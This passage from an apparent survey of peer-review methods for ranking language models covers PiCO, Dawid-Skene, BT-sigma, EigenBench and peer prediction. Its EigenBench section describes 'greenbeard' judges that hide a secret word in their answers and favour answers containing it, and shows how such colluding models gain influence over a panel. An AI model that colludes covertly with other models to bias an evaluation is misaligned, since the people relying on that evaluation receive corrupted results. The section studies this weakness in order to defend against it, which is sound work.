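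The consistency test has a different weakness, which *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) explains with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each answer a strength $\theta$ and assumes that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

If the strengths differ by 0.1, the better answer wins 52% of the time, so the model predicts that a judge will often change its verdict. A changed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake when the strengths differ by 3, because the better answer then wins 95% of the time. A consistency test that counts both changes equally mostly measures how many close pairs it contains, so the paper predicts that such scores are weak evidence of whether a judge ranks answers correctly.

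A judge can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. One that always picks the longer answer will pick it in either order.

### PiCO: weights without an exam

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, do without both the exam and the labels. They had fifteen models answer the same questions and then review one another's answers anonymously. For each pair of answers, five other models chosen at random picked the better one or declared a tie. Every model s has an unknown capability weight $w_s$ between 0 and 1, and a win adds the weight of the reviewer that awarded it. The total score of model j is

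$$G_j = \sum \mathbf{1}\{A_j \succ A_k\}\, w_s$$

where the sum runs over all the reviews in which j's answer met another model's. PiCO then looks for the weights that make scores and weights agree as closely as possible:

$$\max_w \; \text{correlation}(G, w)$$

The weights determine the scores, and the scores in turn determine which weights fit. A computer starts with random weights, calculates the scores, adjusts the weights to raise the correlation, and repeats. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers and fits the weights again, until 60% of the reviewers are gone. (EigenBench, another system, also bases a judge's weight on its standing with the other judges.)

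Ning and colleagues compared PiCO's rankings with human rankings on three collections of chatbot questions. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| PRE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 as the only judge | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

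PiCO did well for a method that uses no labels, but its advantage over PRE is small in practice. On Chatbot Arena, PiCO put 12 of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen models in the wrong order, and PRE put 15. The difference on the other two collections was also two or three pairs.

GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the pool, did slightly better as the only reviewer than PiCO with all fifteen models. It put 11 pairs in the wrong order on Chatbot Arena, 12 on MT-Bench (PiCO averaged 14.5) and 16 on AlpacaEval (PiCO had 17). Ning and colleagues reply that PiCO comes close to the best reviewer without being told which model that is. This is a fair point, but PiCO did not always identify that reviewer. It ranked GPT-3.5 first on Chatbot Arena but only fifth on the other two, behind four models that were worse reviewers. Because PiCO fits the weights to the scores, it probably also gave those four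 more influence than GPT-3.5.

Ning and colleagues also tested the idea behind PiCO by setting the weights by hand. On Chatbot Arena, equal weights gave a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking. Giving more weight to the models that people ranked higher raised this to 0.82, and giving more weight to the lower-ranked models reduced it to 0.72. They expected both changes, but weighting by the human ranking added only 0.02, while the full method added 0.09. Much of PiCO's success probably comes from removing the worst reviewers, since many of the fifteen models judged very badly on their own.

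The objective can also have more than one solution. For example, four models could split into two camps, A and B against C and D, with every model preferring its own camp's answers and none reviewing itself. If A and B have a weight of 1 and the others 0, A and B get the highest scores, and scores and weights correlate perfectly. The correlation is also perfect if C and D have all the weight, because they then get the highest scores, and nothing in the objective favours the better camp. Ning and colleagues ran their fit 1,000 times from different starting points and obtained stable weights, so their fifteen models did not split like this, but stable weights can still favour models for sharing a taste.

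### Do good answerers make good reviewers?

PiCO depends on models that answer better also being better reviewers, and this holds across models of very different ability. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models' accuracy in solving problems with their accuracy in judging solutions, and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 in programming.

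Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found the same for open-ended requests. They ranked 15 models by GPT-4o's preference for their answers, then by how often the models agreed with GPT-4o about other models' answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on a more technical set. Both figures exclude the comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which were more than half of the total. With those included, the correlations were much lower.

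Both rankings used GPT-4o as the standard of quality, so a model that merely resembled GPT-4o would have done well in both. But Liu and colleagues also made a comparison with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. They scored 23 models on how well they judged, combined these scores with results from an instruction-following test that needs no AI judge, and found a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

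The link is much weaker for individual questions. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge whether weaker models' answers were correct, on 21 tasks. Models at first appeared to judge far better when they knew the answer. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score (which drops when a judge rejects correct answers or approves wrong ones) of 91 on questions it could answer itself and 35 on those it could not.

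However, a question that the judge can answer is usually an easy one, so the answer it has to judge is more likely to be correct. The judges also approved too much: on average, each passed between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. A lenient judge looks accurate when most answers are right. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct:

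$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

G means that the judge answers the question correctly, J that it judges the other model's answer correctly, and A that the other model's answer is correct. In an invented example with correlations of 0.4 between G and J, 0.5 between G and A, and 0.6 between J and A, the correlation between G and J falls to 0.14 after controlling for A. In the real data, the link between G and J was also weak after controlling for A.

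Lin and colleagues had each judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This makes models that answer well better reviewers, but it also carries a judge's mistakes into its verdicts, so two models with the same wrong answer would approve each other's work.

Individual models also break the pattern. FastChat-T5 has only 3 billion parameters and ranked 25th of 28 on a human-voted leaderboard. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, it matched people's preferences between summaries 69% of the time, slightly more often than Claude-1, which ranked second. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), four small models solved competition mathematics problems, and then each chose the best of the four solutions.

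| Model | Its own answers correct | Answers it chose correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.5% | 66.4% |

Mistral-7B was by far the worst at solving the problems, but it chose among the four answers about as well as the best solver did. Qwen2.5-7B would have done better by submitting its own answers than by choosing among all four. So answering ability can separate a strong model from a very weak one, but it is a poor basis for weighting models of similar size.

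### Dawid-Skene: estimating each judge's error rates

A much older method infers how accurate the judges are from their verdicts alone. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answer. According to the user's guide to Stan, a programming language for statistics, the same model works for diagnostic tests, with tests in place of doctors.

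The method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates. Suppose judges A, B and C each pass or fail the same 100 answers, half of them good. All three agree on 74 answers. A disagrees with the other two on 2, B on 10 and C on 14, and each of these groups splits evenly between passes and fails.

1. Guess the true labels by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rate as if those labels were correct. A is wrong on 2% of the answers, B on 10% and C on 14%.
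3. Use the error rates to estimate the labels again. Take the two answers on which A disagrees with the others. If A is wrong there and the others are right, the probability of those verdicts is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.0155. If A is right and the others are both wrong, it is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.0137. A is therefore right with a probability of 47%.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each uncertain label in proportion to its probability. A's falls to 1.6%, while B's rises to 10.9% and C's to 15.1%.
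5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the next round, A's probability of being right on those two answers rises to 58%, and the method chooses A's answers over the majority's. The probability settles at 94%, with error rates of 0.2% for A, 11.9% for B and 15.9% for C.

In general, the probability that an item's true label is k, given the verdicts $y_1, \dots, y_J$, is

$$q(k) \propto \alpha_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}$$

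where $\alpha_k$ is how common label k is and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,n}$ is how often judge j gives the verdict n when the truth is k. Because each judge has a full table of such rates, the method can correct for a judge that often passes bad answers but rarely fails good ones.

The product in the formula assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is known, as PRE's weights do. Suppose A and B share a bias and C was right on the 14 answers where it disagreed with both. The 100 sets of verdicts would be the same, so the method would still rate C as the worst judge.

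Torrance (1994) found this pattern in a thesis on diagnostic tests. When some observers make related errors, methods of this kind usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate the error rates of the independent observers. Knowing each judge's true accuracy would not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges in which the method uses the correct error rates and still picks the wrong label, because two of the judges tend to err together.

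### LLM-PeerReview and BT-sigma

Chen, Ji and colleagues applied a version of Dawid-Skene to AI judges in a system called LLM-PeerReview. Four small models each answer a question and score all four answers, and the system returns the answer with the highest combined score. On average across four sets of questions, the chosen answer was good 67.4% of the time with a plain average of the scores and 67.8% with Dawid-Skene weights. The best single model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave good answers 62.7% of the time.

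The weights therefore added less than half a point. They raised accuracy most in mathematics, from 69.5% to 71.0%, and slightly lowered it on open-ended instructions. The scoring method mattered much more. The system reached 59.7% on a smaller sample when each judge saw one answer at a time. It reached 66.8% when each judge saw three at a time, in both orders, so that each answer received six scores from every judge.

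Chen, Ji and colleagues also prove why a diverse panel helps:

$$\text{panel's error} = \text{average judge's error} - \text{spread of the judges}$$

Errors here are squared differences from the true score, and the spread is the average squared difference between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. If an answer deserves a 5 and two judges give it 4 and 8, their errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The panel's mean is 6, so the spread is 4 and the panel's error is 1. If both judges give it an 8, the spread is zero and the second judge doesn't reduce the error.

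A newer method, BT-sigma, estimates the reliability of judges that compare answers in pairs. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, start from the Bradley-Terry model and give each judge k a number $\sigma_k$ that describes how noisy it is:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

The answers' strengths $s$ are the same for all judges. If two answers differ by 1 in strength, a judge with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ should prefer the better one with a probability of 88%, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 2$ with a probability of 62%. A computer fits the strengths and noise levels together to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to those the judges gave. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also extends the Bradley-Terry model to judges of unequal reliability.

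Qian and colleagues tried BT-sigma with eight open models on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Its rankings correlated with human scores at 0.505 on average, compared with 0.494 for the same model without noise levels and 0.452 for a plain average of the judges' probabilities. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. As with PiCO, weighting let the panel about match its best judge without using labels to identify that judge.

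Judges with less estimated noise agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.72), but the noise estimates correlated more strongly with the judges' consistency (0.90). Qian and colleagues measured consistency by counting cycles, in which a judge prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. BT-sigma therefore mainly detects inconsistent judges, which is useful because they are usually bad judges.

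Qian and colleagues argue that a consistent judge can gain weight even if it disagrees with the majority. This can happen when the other judges are noisy enough for the dissenter to shift the common ranking towards its own. If the others are consistent too, BT-sigma will treat the dissenter's verdicts as noise. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, no method without ground truth can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. BT-sigma also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which closed models do not provide.

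### What each scheme needs and what could fool it

| Scheme | What it needs | How a reviewer gains weight | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRE | Human labels for an exam | By agreeing with people on the exam | Exam items unlike the real work, or biased labels |
| Auto-PRE | Answers from models of known strength | By giving steady, relevant verdicts with sensible confidence | A bias that does not depend on the order of the answers |
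| PiCO | Models that both answer and review | By writing answers that influential reviewers like | A group with the same taste, or a good author who judges badly |
| Dawid-Skene | Several verdicts on each of many items | By agreeing with the labels it infers | Judges that make the same mistakes |
| BT-sigma | Preference probabilities for many pairs | By fitting the common ranking closely | A consistent majority with the same bias |

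If most judges on a panel prefer longer answers regardless of quality, those judges would still pass Auto-PRE's consistency test. Its pertinence test would detect them only if they prefer a long answer that is off topic. In PiCO, models that write longer answers would win more comparisons and so gain influence as reviewers. Dawid-Skene and BT-sigma would both rate the few judges who ignore length as unreliable.

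PRE's exam can expose the bias if the human labellers don't share it and the exam includes long, bad answers. Each biased judge then gets a low mark and a small weight. But the mark measures only how often a judge was wrong, not whether other judges were wrong on the same items, so PRE still counts the judges' votes as separate evidence. To correct that, the weights must account for both how many errors each judge makes and how the judges' errors overlap.

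## EigenBench, which weights each judge by its own standing

PiCO weights each model's verdicts by how well that model's own answers do. EigenBench, from Cornell University, follows the same principle but calculates the weights with a formula that has exactly one solution, so it avoids PiCO's problem that two opposite sets of weights can fit the same verdicts equally well. The formula is much older than language models, and its history shows where it can go wrong.

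### PageRank, EigenTrust and Peer Rank

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, described how their new search engine, Google, ranked web pages. A link to a page counts as a vote for it, and votes from highly ranked pages count for more. They explained the score, called PageRank, with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random but about 15% of the time jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the probability that the surfer is on it. They added that limiting the jumps to a few chosen pages can make the ranking nearly impossible to cheat.

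*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) adapted the idea to file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake files as real ones. Each member rates the others by its good and bad downloads from them, and these ratings are converted into shares of trust that add up to 1. The system then weights each member's ratings by the trust that member receives. This assumes that members who share real files also give honest ratings.

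A group of cheats can exploit the system by vouching only for each other. Suppose the honest members mistakenly give such a group 5% of their trust and get none back. Each time the system recalculates the scores, 5% of the honest members' remaining trust moves to the group, until the group has all of it. Kamvar and colleagues prevented this by choosing a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, and giving them a fixed share of trust in every round. With a fixed share of 20%, the group would end up with 17% of the trust instead of 100%.

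In simulations of a file-sharing network where 40% of members were cheats who vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Other simulations added "spies", who shared good files to gain trust and then vouched for the cheats. For the same number of good files, the spies caused about twice as many fake downloads as when the cheats shared some good files themselves. The spies did well because EigenTrust treated anyone who shared good files as a good judge of others.

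Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, applied this kind of weighting to language models with a method called Peer Rank. Five models answered 80 questions and judged each other's answers in pairs. All judges start with equal weights. In each round, the method calculates every model's win rate, rescales the rates so that the best model has 1 and the worst has 0, and turns them into the weights for the next round. It repeats this until the weights converge.

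The rescaling gives the worst model no weight and concentrates influence in the top models. GPT-4 ended with 48.8% of the weight and Claude with 37.7%. In a vote between two answers, GPT-4's choice could lose only if Claude and nearly all the remaining weight opposed it.

The weighted panel matched human preferences on 67.3% of comparisons, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. It also reduced GPT-4's bias towards itself. GPT-4 won 82.2% of its contests when people judged them, 85.6% when GPT-4 did, 80.2% with the weighted panel and 74.9% with an equally weighted panel.

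Li and colleagues compared equal and unequal weights for one close pair of models. On 80 questions, GPT-4 alone matched people 35% of the time, the equally weighted panel 43.75% and the weighted panel 46.25%. The equally weighted panel therefore matched people on seven more questions than GPT-4 alone, and weighting the judges unequally added two more.

### How EigenBench collects verdicts

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, wanted to measure qualities that have no answer key, such as kindness. They describe the quality in a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for the judges. The one for kindness has eight, including whether an answer shows real care or only performs it. The verdicts come from the models themselves:

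1. Two models answer the same question, usually one taken from the online forum Reddit. They do not see the constitution and do not know that anyone will judge their answers.
2. A third model, the judge, reads the constitution and comments on each answer separately. It does not know who wrote them.
3. The judge compares the answers, with its comments beside them, and picks the better one or declares a tie on each criterion.
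4. The judge makes the comparison again with the answers in the opposite order. If it now prefers the other answer, both verdicts count as ties.

The comments in step 2 make the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers but don't remove the problem. In a test with five smaller models, GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs without the comments and 24% with them.

In the main experiment, eight models from eight developers served as both authors and judges. For each constitution, they made about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 questions.

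### From verdicts to weights

BT-sigma assumes that all judges share one ranking of the answers, and it treats departures from that ranking as noise. EigenBench allows judges to value different things. Each model j has a set of numbers $v_j$, its "disposition", which describes its answers. Each judge i has a set of numbers $u_i$, its "lens", which describes what it values. The strength of model j in the eyes of judge i is

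$$s_{ij} = e^{\,u_i \cdot v_j}$$

where the dot means multiplying the two sets of numbers pair by pair and adding the results. Imagine that the numbers stand for warmth and frankness. Model A has 0.4 and 1.2, and model B has 0.8 and 0. A judge that gives warmth a value of 1 and frankness 0.5 arrives at 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so it leans towards A. A judge that cares only about warmth arrives at 0.4 and 0.8, and leans towards B. Neither is being inconsistent.

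The numbers have no labels. A computer chooses them to best predict the verdicts, along with a number $\lambda_i$ for how readily each judge declares ties. When Chang and colleagues had one Claude model play 20 historical figures, the fitted lenses ranged from those of secular figures such as Richard Feynman to those of religious figures such as Pope Francis, so the judges interpreted the same constitution somewhat differently.

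The next step turns the strengths into a trust matrix, T. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best if it saw all the models' answers at once:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{c_{i1} + c_{i2} + \dots + c_{iN}}, \qquad c_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda_i}{2}\sum_{m \neq j}\sqrt{s_{im}\,s_{ij}}$$

N is the number of models, and $c_{ij}$ is the credit that model j earns from judge i. The $\lambda_i$ term gives model j half the credit when it ties for best with one other model. Dividing by the total makes each judge's trust add up to 1.

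The final scores t are the weights that reproduce themselves when the judges use them:

$$t = tT, \quad \text{or} \quad t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

A model's score is the trust it receives from all the judges, and each judge's trust counts in proportion to that judge's own score. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
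| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, the scores are the column averages: 0.400 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.267 for C. These become the judges' weights in the next round. A's score is then 0.400 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.4 + 0.267 × 0.3 = 0.413, while B stays at 0.333 and C drops to 0.253. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250. C's score falls because the highest score it receives comes from itself, and C now has less weight as a judge.

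Chang and colleagues also describe a model's score as the share of time it would spend as judge if each judge chose as its successor the model it thought answered best.

The matrix includes each judge's trust in itself. In the example, if you remove those entries and rescale each row to add up to 1, the scores become 0.373, 0.358 and 0.269. A's lead over B shrinks from 0.083 to 0.015, so most of it came from the judges' votes for themselves. Judges in EigenBench don't know which answer is theirs, but they may still prefer their own style. (Li and colleagues tried removing these votes from Peer Rank and found that the results got worse.)

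EigenBench depends on the assumption that a model that fits the constitution better is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but doubt that plain-spoken models are better judges of plain speaking. In EigenTrust, which was designed for file-sharing, trust starts from experience, because someone who downloads a fake file can usually tell. EigenBench starts from the judges' opinions instead, and nothing in the procedure shows a judge that it preferred the worse answer.

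### Comparison with seven people

To check the kindness scores, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared answers from the same eight models. Each person judged answers to about 50 questions on the eight criteria. Chang and colleagues then calculated how each person and each AI judge divided their trust among the models. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in trust for each model, which gives 0 if the judges divide their trust identically and at most 2.

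The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other's.

However, the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two different people is about 0.366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to each other.

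Noise could produce this result, which looks even better for the models. Each person's figures come from only about 50 questions, while the models judged far more answers. Chance errors therefore affect both sides of a comparison between two people, but mostly one side of a comparison between a person and a model. The people also declared ties much more often than the models did, which evens out their trust. A judge that trusted all eight models equally might therefore have been close to the people too. Chang and colleagues don't report how such a judge would have done, so it is hard to tell how much of the closeness comes from a shared idea of kindness.

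### Ranking models on GPQA without the answers

A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology with known answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged each other's choices without seeing the answer key. If two models had chosen the same option, the comparison counted as a tie.

The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 with the true one. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so EigenBench ordered 93 of the 105 pairs correctly. Chang and colleagues calculate that a random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

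The last four places were all correct. Most of the mistakes were near the top:

| Model | Accuracy on GPQA | True rank | EigenBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 8 | 5 |

The result is good evidence that a panel's opinions can track correctness, but it doesn't show much about whether the weighting helps. Fifteen equal weights would be 0.067 each, and the actual weights ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076. Relative to equal weights, EigenBench shifted about 4.5% of the total influence from the weaker models to the stronger ones. A plain average of the judges' trust would probably have produced nearly the same scores.

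Two Qwen models took the top two places, and a third Qwen model was among the judges. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so a Qwen judge may have preferred another Qwen model's wrong answer because it would have given that answer itself. The study does not test whether sharing a family with a judge contributed to the two models' ranking.

The published ranks weakly suggest that it did. Five models placed higher than they should have, and all five had another model from the same developer on the panel. Of the three models that didn't, Grok 3 Mini and Kimi K2 placed too low, and DeepSeek V3 placed correctly. But twelve of the fifteen models shared a developer with another panel member, so five models picked at random would all do so about a quarter of the time. Some models could also be misplaced because the true scores seem to come from an online leaderboard, and a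 model may have answered the questions better or worse in this experiment than it did there.

In another experiment, on kindness, changing the panel had small, mixed effects on ratings. Claude 4 Sonnet's rating rose from 1530 to 1543 when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku joined the panel, while Haiku's rating was 1427 without Sonnet on the panel and 1420 with it.

### Judges that favour a secret word

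Hiding which model wrote each answer does not prevent favouritism if models can recognise each other in some other way. A developer could train a model to put a secret signal in its answers and to favour any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues call such models "greenbeards", after a thought experiment in biology about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one.

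To imitate this, they instructed GPT-4.1 Mini to use the word "plebeian" in its answers and to prefer answers that contained it. They then added one to five identical copies of this persona to a panel of three ordinary ones.

The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues rescaled the other three personas' scores to keep their average fixed, and these rescaled scores barely moved, even when the greenbeards were the majority. The greenbeards therefore gained influence over the panel without changing how the other three ranked against each other. They did not always obey the instruction to favour the secret word, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, a majority of greenbeards would dominate the ranking.

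This kind of weighting helps such a group because its members' high scores make their votes for each other count for more. Suppose three fair judges and two allies score each other. Each fair judge divides its trust evenly among all five, so the two allies together get 40% of it. Each ally gives 80% of its trust to the pair. If all five judges had equal weight, the allies would receive 56% of the total trust. When judges' weights depend on their scores, the allies' share rises to 67%.

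As in PiCO, a shared preference for long answers would be enough to make models behave this way, even if they had no secret word and no developer had planned it.

### Mixing in human judgments

EigenBench has an optional defence that works like EigenTrust's pre-trusted members. People judge the models' answers, and their judgments receive a fixed share p of the influence, however the models vote. With one person whose trust in the models is h, the scores solve

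$$t = (1-p)\,tT + p\,h$$

With several people, each has a separate share. The people serve only as judges, so they do not compete for scores.

In the example with the two allies, suppose a person with a 30% share places only 20% of their trust in the allies. The allies' score falls from 67% to 47%. If you calculated the models' scores first and mixed in the person's view at the end, it would fall only to 53%. Including human judgments in the formula lowers the score further because they also reduce the weight of the allies' votes.

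Chang and colleagues tested a range of shares for human influence on the scores, using six models and two people. With no human influence, the models' scores generally lay between those the two people would have given. Chang and colleagues do not recommend a particular share. A small share would have little effect against a large group of like-minded judges, while a large one would make the scores depend heavily on a few people.

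### Agents-as-Peers: equal weights and measured biases

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) gave all judges equal weight and measured their biases separately. They had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 35 questions each. Every model then answered all 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10. A model's peer score is the average score its answers received from the other eleven. The peer scores use 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments.

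Margalit and colleagues checked the method on two existing tests with known answers. The models' peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores that models gave themselves correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

These figures compare whole models. Each peer score on TruthfulQA averages eleven judges over 264 questions, so many individual mistakes cancel out. Agreement was weaker for single answers. One of the researchers rated a sample of answers to the models' own questions, and on 540 of them the correlation with the average peer score was 0.520. Another person might have rated them differently, but peer scores that rank models well can still be unreliable for a particular answer.

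The judges scored the answers three times to test the effect of revealing which model wrote each answer or no longer shuffling the answers. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did. Revealing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. When the researchers stopped shuffling, the model whose answer was listed first scored 0.39 points higher than it had with shuffling. The same model was always listed first, so the gain may not apply to other models in that position.

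Some judges were also much harsher than others, and models with high peer scores tended to be harsher (a correlation of −0.685). Part of this correlation arises because a harsh judge lowers every score except its own. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for harshness, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

The models wrote similar questions. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the lists of two or more models, and after removing duplicates and paraphrases, only 346 of the 420 were distinct. In the sample of rated answers, eleven accepted a false premise about a conference. Each question had twelve answers, so probably all but one of the models accepted the same premise. The judges had no web access while scoring, and most would have been assessing a mistake they had just made themselves. Margalit and colleagues warn that agreement between judges shows reliability, not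 correctness.

### PeerBench: a reputation that follows the consensus

EigenBench calculates a judge's weight from one collection of verdicts. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a platform where reviewers build a reputation over time. Its reviewers are registered participants who prove their identity with credentials such as a university email address. They judge the quality of the tests that other participants write for the models, not the models' answers. Poor tests then count for less in the models' scores.

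At least three reviewers give each test a score from −1 to 2, and the test's quality is the average of these scores, weighted by the reviewers' reputations. After each round, the platform updates every reviewer's reputation, which is the correlation between that reviewer's past scores and the final quality of the same tests. A reviewer whose scores are always one point below the final quality has a perfect reputation, because a constant difference does not affect a correlation.

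The weight of a test in the models' scores is

$$w = \max\{0,\; 0.7 \times \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \min(2,\, \rho/100)\}$$

where $\rho$ is the reputation of the person who wrote it. Suppose two reviewers with reputations of 0.9 each give a test a 2, and a third with a reputation of 0.3 gives it −1 because the answer key is wrong. The quality is (1.8 + 1.8 − 0.3) / 2.1 = 1.57, compared with 1.0 for a plain average. If the author has a reputation of 100, the test's weight is 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. The flawed test counts heavily, and the only reviewer who found the flaw will probably lose reputation.

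Reviewers can also see the scores others have given the same test, which makes copying easy. They have a financial reason to copy, too, because the platform can take their deposit if they systematically deviate from the consensus. Cheng and colleagues have the platform publish each test once it retires, so that anyone can report a problem. But the reputation formula compares reviewers only with the consensus, so it does not reward a reviewer whose objection later proves correct.

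## Peer prediction, which rewards informative answers instead of agreement

Rewarding reviewers for matching the consensus, as PeerBench does, discourages correct objections. Two decades ago, economists studying online ratings proposed a solution to this problem called peer prediction, which pays people for how much their reports help predict other people's reports. It needs no ground truth, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted it to score and train language models.

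### Why paying for agreement suppresses bad news

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied. If the site pays raters for agreeing with each other, the buyer earns more by reporting a good experience, so the bad one goes unreported.

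In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones, so 65% of all experiences are good. Suppose one buyer has a bad experience. The product is probably low quality (79%), but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the site pays for agreement, a false report of a good experience earns the payment 54% of the time and an honest report 46%.

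Miller and colleagues have the site convert each report into a forecast of another buyer's report. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other buyer will report "good" with a probability of 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The site then pays the first buyer the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. The buyer with the bad experience can expect:

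- from an honest report, 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- from a false report, 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

A buyer expects to earn more by reporting honestly, because the honest report leads to the forecast that the buyer believes. The logarithm is a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which people expect to earn most from the forecast they think is right. The site can add a constant to make the payments positive and scale them up to cover the effort of writing a careful report.

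Miller and colleagues also considered direct review, in which people rate each other's ratings. They objected that the site would then have the same problem of motivating the people who rate the ratings.

Miller and colleagues' method has two demanding requirements. The site must know all the probabilities in the example, and a rater must not know anything else that helps to predict the other rater's report. They illustrate the second requirement with a "yes man", an employee who has an opinion about a plan but also a good idea of what the boss thinks. If the boss's opinion determines the employee's pay, no scoring formula can elicit the employee's own opinion alone. An AI judge that can guess how other judges will respond is in a similar position.

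### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities by having a third person, the expert, supply them. In one example, Bob (the source) and Carol (the target) grade the same paper, and Alice (the expert) predicts Carol's grade before and after seeing Bob's. Bob earns more if his grade improves Alice's prediction.

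Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted this to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. They take turns as source and target, and a separate model acts as the expert. The source's score is

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

where both probabilities come from the expert. With natural logarithms, the score works out as follows:

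| Probability of the target's answer before the expert sees the source's | Probability afterwards | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

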